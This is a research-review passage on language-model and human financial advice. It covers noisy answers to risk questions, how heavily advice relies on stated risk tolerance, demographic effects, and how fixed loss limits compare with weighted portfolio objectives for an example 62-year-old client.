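*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the client's own answer changes. It starts with the US Survey of Consumer Finances, which interviewed the same households in 2007 and 2009 and asked each time how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers from none to substantial. In 3,712 households, the same person answered both times. Of these people, 41% chose a different answer in 2009, and 7.5% moved by at least two levels. The correlation between the two answers, a measure of retest reliability, was 0.47. A correlation of 1 would mean that people ranked in exactly the same order both times.

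The 2008 financial crisis came between the interviews, so some people had probably changed their minds. But the average answer rose only from 1.72 to 1.83 on a scale of 1 to 4, which rules out a large shift in one direction, though real changes in opposite directions could still have cancelled out. A smaller study in Berlin used a 0–10 scale and retested 109 people after six months, with no crisis in between. The correlation between their two answers was 0.54, and a third of them changed their answer by two points or more.

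The researchers then drew 800 households from the American panel, all with at least $5,000 in financial assets. They gave seven language models each household's age, education, income, wealth and risk answer, and asked what percentage of its financial assets the household should hold in stocks. Each model advised every household twice, once with the 2007 risk answer and once with the 2009 answer, with everything else kept at its 2007 value. The researchers also sent identical prompts twice for the first 200 households to see how much the advice varied by chance.

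| Model | Average change in stock share, all households (points) | Average change where the answer changed (points) | Same prompt twice (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
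| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The average swing was therefore 10 to 16 percentage points, even though more than half of the households gave the same answer both times. Chance variation in the models' replies explains little of this swing. For a client with $200,000, a one-level change in the answer would move roughly $39,000 to $57,000 into or out of stocks, depending on the model.

The result held up well when Bakshi and colleagues varied the set-up. The swing was 11 to 18 points with the Swiss and German six-month retest data. Telling the models that they were fiduciaries who must act in the client's best interest hardly changed the result, and neither did setting them to answer with minimal randomness.

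Younger clients got the least stable advice, with an average swing of 20 points for households under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and those changes also moved the models' advice more, partly because the models capped older clients' stock holdings. Less wealthy households had larger swings too, but that difference mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for age and other facts.

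A limit based on risk capacity would reduce some of the effect of this noise. If a firm caps the 62-year-old at 50% in stocks, a new answer that raises the model's recommended share from 45% to 70% increases her stock holdings by only five percentage points. But the cap depends on her stated need for $150,000, and she might give a different figure next time. The audit held the financial facts fixed, so it does not show how reliably people state their future spending.

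### How much weight a noisy answer deserves

Advice should change somewhat with a client's answer, because her attitude to risk matters and her answer is evidence of it. A standard result from classical test theory, the statistics of imperfect tests, gives an estimate of how much the advice should change.

Suppose a client's answer is *x* = *t* + *e*, where *t* is her true attitude and *e* is random noise. The reliability of the answer, ρ, is the share of the variance in answers that comes from true attitudes, or var(*t*) ÷ var(*x*). If the noise in one answer is independent of the noise in the next, the correlation between the two answers equals ρ, which is why Bakshi and colleagues use 0.47 for ρ.

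An adviser also knows facts such as the client's age and income. Let *m* be the answer those facts predict, and let *R*² be the share of the variance in answers that they explain, which was 0.21 in the panel. A sensible estimate of her attitude starts at *m* and moves part of the way towards what she said:

estimated attitude = *m* + λ(*x* − *m*)

The best value of λ is the slope from a regression of *t* − *m* on *x* − *m*, which is their covariance divided by var(*x* − *m*). Since *x* − *m* = (*t* − *m*) + *e* and the noise is unrelated to everything else, the covariance is just var(*t* − *m*). The facts predict the attitude as well as the answer, so var(*t* − *m*) = var(*t*) − var(*m*) and var(*x* − *m*) = var(*x*) − var(*m*). Dividing top and bottom by var(*x*) gives

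λ = (ρ − *R*²) ÷ (1 − *R*²) = (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

Out of 100 units of variation in people's answers, 47 are attitude and 53 are noise. The facts account for 21 of the 47. Of the 79 units the facts can't explain, 26 are attitude, or about a third. So if the facts predict level 2 and the client answers 3, the estimate of her attitude is 2.33. If she answers 4 next time, it rises to 2.67.

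The models overreact by this standard. To measure each model's full response, the researchers told it that answers to the question were very reliable. Five models responded almost exactly as they had without this note. Without it, Claude Haiku 5.5 had shown 89% of its full response and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had shown 77%, whereas the formula gives 33%. Overall, the advice changed 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it would have if each model had applied the discount.

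This claim needs five assumptions:

- The answer is attitude plus noise, and the noise is independent of the attitude.
- The noise is also independent of the facts in the profile.
- The model's advice is linear in the answer and the facts.
- The correlation between repeated answers measures their reliability.
- A model told that the answer is very reliable shows its full, undiscounted response to attitude.

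The last assumption is hard to verify, since a model's advice might be unaffected by the note, or the model might give the answer more weight because of it. The linearity assumption is only roughly true, because advice changes less at the top of the risk scale. When the researchers treated the four answers as ranges on a continuous scale, λ rose to 0.40 and the excess fell to between 2.0 and 2.7 times.

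The size of the excess depends most on the assumed reliability. If many people really changed their minds between 2007 and 2009, a reliability of 0.47 is too low. The table shows results for higher reliabilities, with *R*² held at 0.21.

| Assumed reliability (ρ) | Discount (λ) | Actual swing ÷ discounted swing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.47 | 0.33 | 2.4 to 3.3 |
| 0.57 | 0.46 | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
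| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.1 to 1.5 |

Even at a reliability of 0.80, higher than any single-question retest the researchers know of, six of the seven models still overreact, while the seventh, Claude Sonnet 5.5, is statistically compatible with the benchmark. The benchmark only tests whether a model is consistent with its own view of how a client's attitude to risk should affect advice, so a model could meet it and still recommend far too much in stocks.

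### Four ways to steady the advice

The easiest remedy is to add a warning to the prompt. Bakshi and colleagues added a line saying that answers to the risk question were not very reliable and that about four in ten people chose a different answer a couple of years later. This cut the average swing by 4 to 9 points for six models but hardly changed it for GPT-6.1 Sol.

But the warning pulled clients towards a generic middle portfolio. The average recommended stock share rose from 4% to 22% for those who had refused all financial risk, and fell by 6 to 8 percentage points for those at the two riskiest levels. The formula would have pulled each client towards what her own facts predicted and barely changed the average recommendation. A firm that wants to discount answers should probably do the calculation in its own software, as the researchers suggest, where it can check the result and explain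 it to the client.

Asking clients more questions mostly made the advice more cautious. The researchers added clients' answers to three questions about how likely they were to make particular investments, such as putting 10% of their income in a growth fund. The swing fell for most models, but the differences in advice between clients fell by about as much. The average recommendation also dropped by 6 to 12 points.

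Asking several questions about the same attitude and averaging the answers might measure it more reliably. If *n* questions measure the attitude equally well and their errors are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of their average as *n*ρ ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the reliability of a single question. For three questions that each have a reliability of 0.47, the average would have a reliability of 0.73. Averaging would cut the noise from 53 units to about 18 and raise λ from 0.33 to about 0.6, so the adviser could give much more weight to what the client said. Nobody has tested this remedy in the audit, and if all three questions had the same confusing wording, they would share errors that averaging would not remove.

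The most promising remedy was to ask the client about the change. The researchers tested this on 200 households with scripted replies. Each client gave a new answer one level away from the one on file. The adviser then asked which statement described the client's current willingness to take risk and whether any difference was deliberate, a misunderstanding or a sign of uncertainty. In one version the client said she had misunderstood and her earlier answer still held, and in another she said she had deliberately changed her mind.

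| Average of the seven models | Swing after a mistaken answer (points) | Share of the response to a real change that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advise at once | 33.5 | 100% |
| Warn the model that answers are noisy | 17.8 | 52% |
| Ask one clarifying question | 1.9 | 112% |

The 33.5 is larger than the swings in the main audit because every client in this test changed her answer. The warning reduced the models' response to both mistakes and real changes, since the models could not tell them apart. After the clarifying question, the models almost ignored the mistakes and responded slightly more to the real changes than before. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, so the benefit came from the information rather than the conversation.

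Real clients will be harder to interpret. The script supplied the question and gave every client a clear reply, and no client said she was unsure, although the question offered that option. The test also relied on an earlier answer, which a new client doesn't have. The adviser could instead look for conflicts within a new client's profile. One provider's tool in the FSA review did this by asking several questions about each concept and prompting the adviser to discuss any contradictory answers with the client.

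The wording of the question also matters. A chatbot that asks "Did you misunderstand?" only when a client becomes more cautious would gradually push its clients into riskier portfolios. An operator could catch this by counting how often the system questions changes in each direction and how often clients then reverse them. The main audit costs about $98 in model fees, so a firm could rerun it on its own returning clients whenever it changes the model.

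### When steadier advice ignores the client

A client decides how much risk she is willing to take. If an adviser adjusts her answer to a risk question towards what people of her age and income usually say, the advice becomes steadier, and the estimate may be more accurate on average. But some clients who refuse all risk mean it, and one answer can't show whether a particular client is among them.

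Suppose that the 62-year-old had refused all risk instead of welcoming it. If stocks halved, she would lose $4,000 of the $8,000 she would hold in stocks at a 4% allocation, or $22,000 of the $44,000 she would hold at 22%. Both losses are well within the $50,000 she can afford to lose, so a limit based on her capacity would allow either portfolio. Her stated preference would need separate protection, which European law already formally provides through its separate test of risk tolerance.

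An AI adviser could apply this by treating a client's refusal of risk as a limit that only she can raise. The adviser could still question the refusal, explain what inflation might do to her cash and show her what a small holding in stocks would involve. But it could not conclude from statistics that she probably didn't mean what she said.

The drawback of this rule is that measurement errors can make portfolios more cautious but not riskier. A 30-year-old who ticks "no risk" by mistake and never answers the follow-up question could spend years in cash and miss a lot of growth. The adviser should therefore ask her again after a few months instead of leaving the ceiling in place. If she says she is unsure, starting with a low ceiling still seems better, since she can buy stocks later but can't undo a loss she never agreed to risk.

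## Whether human and AI advisers use the whole profile

An accurate profile helps a client only if her adviser uses it. The 62-year-old's file might record her age, her savings and the $150,000 she needs in three years, but her adviser might still look mainly at her willingness to take risks or recommend much the same portfolio to every client. A reviewer can't detect either habit from a single file, so researchers compare the advice that many different clients receive.

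### Human advisers and their own tastes

*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) studied client accounts at three Canadian firms from 1999 to 2012. Its main sample covers 581,044 clients and 5,920 advisers, who recommended mutual funds but could not trade at their own discretion. The firms recorded each client's risk tolerance, age, time horizon, income, net worth and financial knowledge. The researchers tested how well these facts predicted the share of the client's portfolio held in stocks.

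Of the client facts, risk tolerance made the most difference to how much clients held in stocks. The least tolerant clients held about 40% in stocks on average, and the most tolerant held about 80%. Stock holdings peaked before age 40 and fell by 5 to 10 percentage points towards retirement, while income made almost no difference. But all the client facts together explained only 13.1% of the variation in stock holdings. Adding the identity of each client's adviser raised the figure to 31.6%. Among clients with the same recorded facts, those with an adviser at the 75th percentile of riskiness held 20 percentage points more in stocks than those with an adviser at the 25th, a difference of $40,000 for someone with $200,000.

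Some of this could come from clients choosing advisers with similar views. To check, Foerster and colleagues looked at clients who had to switch because their adviser had died, retired or left the business. Clients' own fixed tendencies explained 31.3% of the variation in the share of new investments that went into stocks, and also accounting for the adviser raised this to 47.5%. The same client therefore tended to end up with a different portfolio under a new adviser.

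Many advisers seem to recommend what they would buy themselves. In one study, an adviser with 10 percentage points more in stocks had clients with about 2.5 points more, after adjusting for the clients' own characteristics. The study observed what clients held, not what advisers told them, so some clients may have ignored better advice. Client characteristics and advisers together explained less than a third of the variation in clients' stock shares.

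An experiment can remove both the matching and the clients' own decisions. In *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), 190 private-banking advisers in Western Europe read descriptions of the same ten fictional clients and chose one of seven portfolios for each. The advisers responded mostly to the descriptions, but those with riskier portfolios of their own were more likely to recommend the riskiest options.

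The researchers then gave the task to ChatGPT and Gemini. When the prompt included a human adviser's personal details and holdings, Gemini's recommendations leaned strongly towards that adviser's own portfolio, while ChatGPT's hardly did. Without those details, Gemini's bias essentially disappeared. A bank that gives its staff an AI assistant should therefore keep employees' own holdings out of the prompt.

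### How much of the advice one answer predicts

A language model can base its advice on one or two facts from a client's profile when the decision should depend on many. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) calls this "heuristic collapse".

Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4) advised 1,000 invented clients. They divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency, and explained their choices. The clients differed in age, income, savings, debts, dependants, risk tolerance, time horizon and several other respects. These facts varied almost independently, so that the effect of each could be separated.

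Ross and Lo grouped the products into seven asset classes. For each one, they fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the allocation from the client's facts. This was either a random forest, which averages many decision trees, or a ridge regression, which adds up the facts with a weight on each. They could then measure how much each fact contributed to the prediction. If *s*ⱼ is fact *j*'s share of the total importance, their concentration index is

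FC = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

Suppose an adviser has five facts about each client. If each fact carries 20% of the importance, the index is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20, the lowest possible value with five facts. If risk tolerance carries 88% and each of the other four carries 3%, the index is 0.88² + 4 × 0.03² ≈ 0.78. An adviser that used only one fact would score 1. GPT-4o's index for stocks was 0.78, about the same as in the second example.

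Ross and Lo report that risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight across most models, while GPT-5.4 used more of the profile. In their appendix, the range for stocks is 54% to 88%, with GPT-5.4 Mini lowest, slightly below the full GPT-5.4.

| Model | Weight on risk tolerance for stocks | With web search | Overlap between clients' portfolios | With web search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
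| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | 0.36 | 0.43 |

The client facts predicted 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's stock allocations, compared with 13% of the variation in what the Canadian clients held. The comparison favors GPT-4o because its clients were invented and consisted only of their profiles, while real clients differ in ways that no form records and can reject advice. It still suggests that the two kinds of adviser fail differently, since the human advisers made limited use of the profile and GPT-4o applied one part of it very consistently.

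Relying mostly on one fact about the client is sometimes reasonable. GPT-4o put 84% of the weight on whether the client had an education goal when allocating money to tax-advantaged accounts, which seems sensible because one of those accounts was a college savings plan. For cash and savings, GPT-4o put 82% of the weight on risk tolerance, whereas GPT-5.4 put the most weight, 30%, on the client's liquid assets. How much cash a client holds should depend heavily on when she needs the money, so GPT-4o's reliance on risk tolerance looks worse for cash than for stocks.

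The overlap columns compare clients two at a time. Ross and Lo found the smaller and larger of the two clients' allocations to each product, then divided the sum of the smaller allocations by the sum of the larger ones, so identical portfolios score 1. If one client has 60% in a stock fund and 40% in a bond fund, and another has the reverse, their overlap is (40 + 40) ÷ (60 + 60) ≈ 0.67.

GPT-4o's portfolios overlapped least, although its stock allocations depended most on a single answer in the client's profile. The overlap measure counts two stock funds as different products, so clients with the same share in stocks can appear to have quite distinct portfolios. An operator will therefore learn little about whether its AI adviser personalises advice from how varied the portfolios look.

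With web search, all four models spread the money across more asset classes, but the three GPT-5.4 models' portfolios also became more alike. Ross and Lo suggest that the search results pulled advice towards a common set of current products. The models rarely searched unless the prompt required it, so a developer who makes search available without requiring it may see neither effect.

It's less clear whether search made the models use more of the profile. The index fell by 65% for GPT-4o's allocations to cash. For its allocations to stocks, the paper's text reports a 16% rise in the index, which is hard to reconcile with the appendix, where the share of weight on one fact falls from 88% to 81%. If one fact carries 81% of the weight, the index can't exceed 0.69.

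Written explanations wouldn't have shown whether the advisers used the whole profile. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* gave leading models the same portfolio problem in 21 countries, using each country's own language. The models' explanations mentioned local circumstances, but their advice was nearly uniform. A suitability report that mentions the 62-year-old's $150,000 therefore doesn't prove that the figure affected her portfolio.

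### What a test without a right answer can show

Ross and Lo's audit doesn't depend on knowing the correct portfolio for each of its 1,000 clients, which nobody knows because it would depend on disputed assumptions about future returns. They argue that, whatever the right rule is, one answer in a client's profile should not be enough to predict the resulting portfolio, because suitability depends on her capacity for risk as well as her willingness to take it.

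The disadvantage is that the audit cannot show that any particular client received unsuitable advice. Importance measures how much a factor affects the advice but not in which direction, so a model that gave more stocks to clients with shorter time horizons could get the same index as one that gave them fewer. A model might also get a very low index, which counts as a good score, and still advise badly because it gave marital status as much weight as cash needs.

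The index could even penalise an adviser for using a sensible fixed limit. Suppose an adviser bases each client's share in stocks on her risk tolerance, but caps it at what her capacity allows. If capacity is the tighter limit for only 5 clients in 100, risk tolerance will predict nearly all of the advice, and the index will be high even though the adviser has protected all five. Some of Ross and Lo's invented clients had savings of about $8 million, so their capacity may seldom have been the tighter limit.

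A developer can check whether a model uses the whole profile by testing it on clients for whom the limit matters. One could invent several hundred clients who each have $200,000 and welcome high risk, and vary only how much they need in three years. If stocks might lose half their value, a client who needs $100,000 can hold up to 100% in stocks, one who needs $150,000 up to 50%, and one who needs $180,000 up to 20%. The test has a right answer, at least for the upper limit, and a model that considers only risk tolerance would fail it.

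### Whether relying on risk tolerance is a mistake

Researchers disagree about whether heavy reliance on risk tolerance is appropriate. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. Ross and Lo report that Fieberg and colleagues found the same reliance on stated risk tolerance but considered it broadly appropriate under modern portfolio theory.

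In the simplest version of that theory, attitude to risk explains all the differences between investors. The best share in stocks is the expected return on stocks minus the safe return, divided by the investor's aversion to risk times the square of the volatility. If stocks return 7% with 20% volatility and safe assets return 2%, as Hens and Nordlie assumed, the share is

0.05 ÷ (*A* × 0.2²) = 1.25 ÷ *A*

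where *A* measures her aversion to risk. An investor with an *A* of 1.25 should hold 100% in stocks, and one with an *A* of 5 should hold 25%. Her age and time horizon don't appear in the formula, and neither does her income.

The formula assumes that an investor who loses money can spend less later. The 62-year-old can't, because she needs $150,000 in three years. A model that followed the formula could still put all her savings in stocks. Ross and Lo therefore have the better argument for clients with fixed commitments. For a wealthy client who could absorb any plausible loss, Fieberg and colleagues' position is reasonable. Even then, an adviser shouldn't follow a single answer about risk too closely, because such answers are unstable.

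Richer theories take account of the rest of a person's life. Life-cycle theory describes how people should save, spend and invest as they age, given uncertain wages and returns. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) used this theory to judge advice from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice, then simulated people who followed the models' advice every year from the start of their working lives.

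Following the advice would bring most of these people closer to the theory than they are now. If they followed GPT-5.2's advice, more than 99% would own stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and the share they hold in stocks would decline after age 45. The August version of *AI Financial Advice* (2026) adds that almost everyone would have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. It describes the comparison as intentionally qualitative, because a precise target would depend on the life-cycle model's assumptions.

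This is consistent with Ross and Lo, because a model can recommend fewer stocks to older people on average and still vary its advice between clients mostly by risk tolerance. People's current behaviour is also a low standard, since many of the adults surveyed had little in savings.

On finer points, the advice relied on rules of thumb. The spending cuts it recommended after a job loss were too sharp, even for people with savings to draw on, and the spending it recommended in retirement was too low. It also let the share in stocks drift with the market. A prompt that described the person's finances in full and referred to life-cycle planning improved the spending advice but did not increase rebalancing.

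After a 30% fall in stocks, ordinary rebalancing would have the 62-year-old buy more to get back to 50%, which could leave her $22,500 short, as in the earlier example. Letting her portfolio drift would still leave her $15,000 short if stocks then halved. Only an adviser that considered her savings and cash needs together would tell her to sell some of her stocks.

Newer models seem to pay more attention to time horizon. *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich, 2023) found that GPT-4's portfolios reflected the client's risk capacity as well as risk tolerance, but changed little with time horizon. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), a study from Bond University in Australia, tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on 1,000 invented clients. Risk tolerance and time horizon were by far the strongest influences on all three models.

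The Bond study's design may explain part of the contrast. Its models chose among only three portfolios, with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks, and each profile had only nine facts. The profiles left out savings and debts, so the study can't show whether the models would stay within a client's capacity for loss. If the 62-year-old got the middle portfolio and stocks lost half their value, she would be $10,000 short.

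Two other results suggest that capacity remains a weak point. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* found that models failed to account for a household's balance sheet even when the prompt stated it. In a laboratory study with 64 participants, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) found that AI advisers often matched human ones at finding out what clients wanted but could struggle to resolve conflicting needs. The 62-year-old's taste for risk conflicts with her need for the money in this way.

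Participants in that study were also more satisfied with an extroverted AI adviser, and placed more emotional trust in it, even though it gave worse advice. High satisfaction scores are therefore weak evidence that an AI adviser has understood its clients.

### The model as the new adviser effect

In Canada, a client's portfolio depended heavily on which adviser she had, and with AI advisers it may depend on which model she uses. The Bond study presented every profile to each of three models five times. All three models agreed on only 73% of clients. Chance explains little of this disagreement, because 83% to 92% of clients, depending on the model, got the same recommendation all five times. GPT and Gemini agreed on 94% of clients, but Claude chose the middle portfolio for many of the clients whom the other two had put in the safest one.

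GPT had an estimated 4% chance of recommending the riskiest portfolio to one 45-year-old man with a moderate risk tolerance and a 30-year horizon, compared with 17% for Claude and 37% for Gemini. Bond's researchers picked this client because he was near the boundary between two portfolios, so the differences would be smaller for most clients. Some facts also moved the models' recommendations in opposite directions. GPT and Gemini recommended less risk for someone saving for education than for someone saving for retirement, while Claude recommended more.

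Each Canadian adviser's tastes affected a median of 24 clients, but a popular model could apply the same tendency to millions. However, a firm can measure a model's tendency before the model advises any client, which would be hard to do with every adviser it hires.

Models also differ in their attitudes to risk when told almost nothing about the person. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, asked three older models to answer a standard risk questionnaire as if they were individual investors, 100 times each. GPT-4o's average risk score was about 25, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 each scored about 20. Assigning the models an explicit attitude changed the scores much more, to averages of about 10 for a risk-averse person and 34 to 39 for a risk-seeking one. A model's default attitude will therefore probably matter most for clients who haven't said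 how they feel about risk.

General-purpose models seem to give more cautious recommendations than human professionals. In Baeckström and Matkovskyy's experiment, the human advisers' recommendations averaged 3.68 on the seven-step scale. When the prompt left out the advisers' details, ChatGPT's average was 0.19 steps lower and Gemini's was 1.15 steps lower. The models also used a narrower range of portfolios, so they distinguished less sharply between cautious and adventurous clients.

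According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), the published version of the study found that this caution costs up to £42,000 per £100,000 invested over 20 years. Portfolio Adviser's *AI investment advice could reduce returns by £42k* reports that this loss is 18% of what the average human recommendation would have produced. However, human advisers' fees would erase much of that advantage. Fees in the Canadian accounts averaged almost 2.7% a year.

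These figures use the human average as the standard, although advisers who project their own tastes onto clients may well recommend too much risk. They also depend on a long horizon. The 62-year-old needs most of her money in three years, so growth over 20 years matters little to her, and a model that is cautious with everyone might suit her by accident. The same model would be too cautious for a 30-year-old who could comfortably hold more in stocks.

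### Gender, ethnicity and missing facts

Some facts, mainly gender and ethnicity, should not affect a portfolio once the adviser knows the client's finances and preferences. But researchers have found small, inconsistent effects of both.

Choukhmane and colleagues found that average wealth at retirement would be about 5% higher if people followed the advice AI models gave in response to men's prompts rather than women's. The models recommended smaller stock holdings in response to women's prompts. To find out why, the researchers took prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added a label such as "I am a man" at random. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended stock holdings came from what men and women had written, and one-third from the label.

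In the Bond study, GPT 5.5 and Gemini showed no clear gender effect, while Claude recommended slightly more risk to women. If a man had a 17% chance of getting Claude's riskiest portfolio, an otherwise identical woman would have about a 23% chance. Gemini was a little more cautious with non-white clients. For the 45-year-old near the boundary, the estimated chance that Gemini would recommend the riskiest portfolio was 37% if the client was white and 27% to 29% if the client was Black, Hispanic or Asian. The study found no effect of ethnicity for GPT or Claude, but it could have missed small ones. It also did not establish that Gemini's response to ethnicity differed from the other two models'.

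The two studies may disagree about gender partly because their prompts contained different amounts of information. Bond's researchers told the models each client's risk tolerance, horizon, goal and income, which left little to infer from gender. People who write their own prompts often leave out these details. FINRA does not let a broker assume missing facts, but a language model may assume them without disclosing it.

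Cho and colleagues found that such an inference can be strong. When they told GPT-4o that it was a person with no investing experience, its average risk score was about 10, slightly below its score as someone explicitly risk-averse. Their test measured how the model played a character, not how it advised a client. Still, an AI adviser that made the same inference might treat a client who says only "I'm new to this" as if she had refused to take risk.

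Developers should therefore test for demographic effects with incomplete profiles as well as complete ones. If the advice changes with a client's gender only when her risk tolerance is missing, the adviser is probably inferring her risk tolerance from her gender. Making the model ask her is safer than telling it to ignore gender, because it could still infer her risk tolerance from her job or age.

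## Fixed limits and weighted objectives compared

An adviser that has asked for the missing facts still needs a way to combine them. For the 62-year-old, a weighted objective and a fixed limit can produce almost the same portfolio one month and very different ones the next, because the weighted objective's result depends heavily on the return the adviser expects from stocks.

### The same client under both methods

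The standard weighted objective in portfolio theory is a score that rises with expected return and falls with risk. Let *w* be the share of her savings in stocks and μ the return the adviser expects from stocks above the return on cash. Let σ be their volatility, which measures how widely yearly returns spread around their average, and let γ be the weight on risk. The adviser chooses *w* to maximise

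*w*μ − (γ/2)*w*²σ²

The gain from adding stocks grows in proportion to *w*, but the penalty for risk grows with its square, so beyond some point more stocks lower the score. At that point the derivative, μ − γ*w*σ², is zero, which gives the same formula as before, now with γ as her aversion to risk:

*w* = μ ÷ (γσ²)

If μ is 5%, σ is 16% and γ is 4, the recommended share in stocks is 0.05 ÷ (4 × 0.0256), or about 49%. A γ of 4 is moderate, and a client who welcomes high risk might well be given a lower one. But 49% is just under the 50% ceiling that protects her $150,000 if stocks halve, so a tester who saw only this recommendation would conclude that the weighted objective keeps her within her capacity for loss.

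If the adviser raises its forecast to 8%, the formula gives 78%. Nothing about the client has changed, but she would now be about $28,000 short if stocks halved. A lower volatility estimate has a similar effect. After a calm year, the adviser might estimate σ at 12%, and the formula would give 87% even with the original forecast.

A builder who wants the formula always to give 50% would have to set γ to μ ÷ (0.5σ²), which changes with the forecast.

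| Expected return above cash | Volatility | Share in stocks if γ = 4 | γ that gives exactly 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 16% | 29% | 2.3 |
| 5% | 16% | 49% | 3.9 |
| 8% | 16% | 78% | 6.25 |
| 5% | 12% | 87% | 6.9 |

So at a given volatility, a weight matches the limit at only one forecast. The formula also leaves out her savings and her need, so it would still give 49% after a market fall that cut her savings to $170,000 and her ceiling to 24%. Matching the new ceiling would require a γ of about 8.3.

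With a fixed limit, the adviser maximises the same score but considers only portfolios with *w* at or below 0.5. It recommends 49% in stocks at the 5% forecast and 50% at the 8% forecast. The builder can also calculate the limit's apparent cost. At the 8% forecast, each further percentage point in stocks would improve the score by the equivalent of about $58 a year on her $200,000.

Given that figure, one compromise is for the adviser to subtract a penalty for every point above 50%. A penalty of $100 a year per point would keep her at 50% for any forecast up to about 10%. This works much better than adjusting γ, but a sufficiently optimistic forecast would still take her above 50%.

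### Limits on the chance of a loss

Her ceiling protects her in one bad case, a fall of half. Das, Markowitz and colleagues (2010), in *Portfolio Optimization with Mental Accounts*, limit the probability of a bad result instead. The investor names a threshold return, *H*, and the highest probability, α, that she will accept of doing worse. The adviser then looks for the portfolio with the highest expected return that satisfies

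Prob(return ≤ *H*) ≤ α

If returns follow a normal distribution, the portfolio's expected return minus *z* standard deviations must be at least *H*. The value of *z* is 1.64 when α is 5% and 2.33 when α is 1%.

The 62-year-old can lose $50,000, so her *H* is −25% over three years. Suppose cash keeps its value and each year's stock return is independent of the last. At the 5% forecast, her portfolio has an expected three-year return of about 0.15*w* and a standard deviation of 0.16 × √3 × *w*, or 0.277*w*. The condition becomes

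*w* ≤ 0.25 ÷ (0.277*z* − 0.15)

| Highest acceptable chance of losing more than $50,000 | Most in stocks, 5% forecast | Most in stocks, 8% forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 82% | 100% |
| 1% | 51% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 35% | 41% |

These limits also change with the forecast, though less than the weighted answer did. Capping the chance of a shortfall at 5% still allows her to hold 82% in stocks, which would leave her about $32,000 short if stocks halved, because the cap doesn't limit the size of a shortfall. The normal distribution also tends to understate the risk of a crash. Under these assumptions, stocks have only about a 1% chance of halving in three years, but American stocks fell by more than half between October 2007 and March 2009.

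Das and colleagues show that each of these limits corresponds to a particular risk weight, γ. In their example, an investor accepts a 5% chance of losing more than 10% in her retirement account, which implies a γ of about 3.8. For money she plans to leave to her heirs, she accepts a 20% chance of losing more than 15%, which implies a γ of about 0.9. The implied weight also depends on the forecasts for every asset, so a builder who converted a client's limit into a weight would have to redo the conversion whenever the forecasts changed.

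The paper's practical argument for thresholds is that people can state them more accurately than a risk weight (γ). The paper assumes this rather than testing it, but it seems likely, since a client is more likely to say "I can't lose more than $50,000" than "my γ is 4." By the paper's own measure, mistakes in the weight do fairly little harm. For the retirement account, getting γ wrong by 20% costs the equivalent of about 0.11% a year in return. However, that measure counts only average return and volatility, so it would not reflect a bill the client couldn't pay.

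*Portfolio selection with mental accounts and estimation risk* (Alexander, Baptista and Yan, 2017) accounts for the uncertainty of forecasts in practice. For a wide range of goals, portfolios based on thresholds notably outperformed those based on plausible risk weights. The investors in the study could sell short, meaning sell borrowed assets, which few retail clients do.

In one of Das and colleagues' examples, the threshold is a gain of 10%, and more cautious portfolios are more likely to miss it. An AI adviser told to minimise the chance of missing an ambitious goal would therefore recommend more risk. A limit meant to protect the 62-year-old must use the amount she can't do without as its threshold, rather than the amount she hopes to have.

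### Goals in strict order

An adviser can also rank a client's goals strictly, so that a lower goal matters only when portfolios tie on every higher one. Economists call this a lexicographic ordering because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter affects the order of two words only if their first letters match. Real investors seem to rank their goals less strictly. Retirement Income Journal's *The Case for Behavioral Portfolio Theory* describes people who see their portfolios as a pyramid of layers, each with its own goal, but it recommends balancing those goals rather than ranking them strictly.

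How the top goal is worded determines whether the lower ones affect the choice. If the 62-year-old's top goal is to keep at least $150,000 when stocks halve, every portfolio with up to 50% in stocks meets it, and the adviser can use her taste for risk to choose among them. If the goal is to keep as much as possible when stocks halve, the adviser must always choose cash, whatever her taste for risk.

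Strict ordering is most useful when a limit can't be met. Suppose her savings drop to $140,000. No portfolio would leave her with $150,000 after stocks halved, so a program with a fixed limit has no solution. It may stop with an error or, if the programmer was careless, drop the limit and recommend 49% in stocks. With strictly ordered goals, the program can minimize the shortfall in the bad case. It would recommend all cash, which would leave her $10,000 short.

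She might reasonably object that holding only cash makes the shortfall certain, while some stocks would give her a fair chance of closing the gap. Before it optimises anything, the adviser should ask her whether she could manage with $140,000, or perhaps with $120,000, because the case for that gamble depends on her answer.

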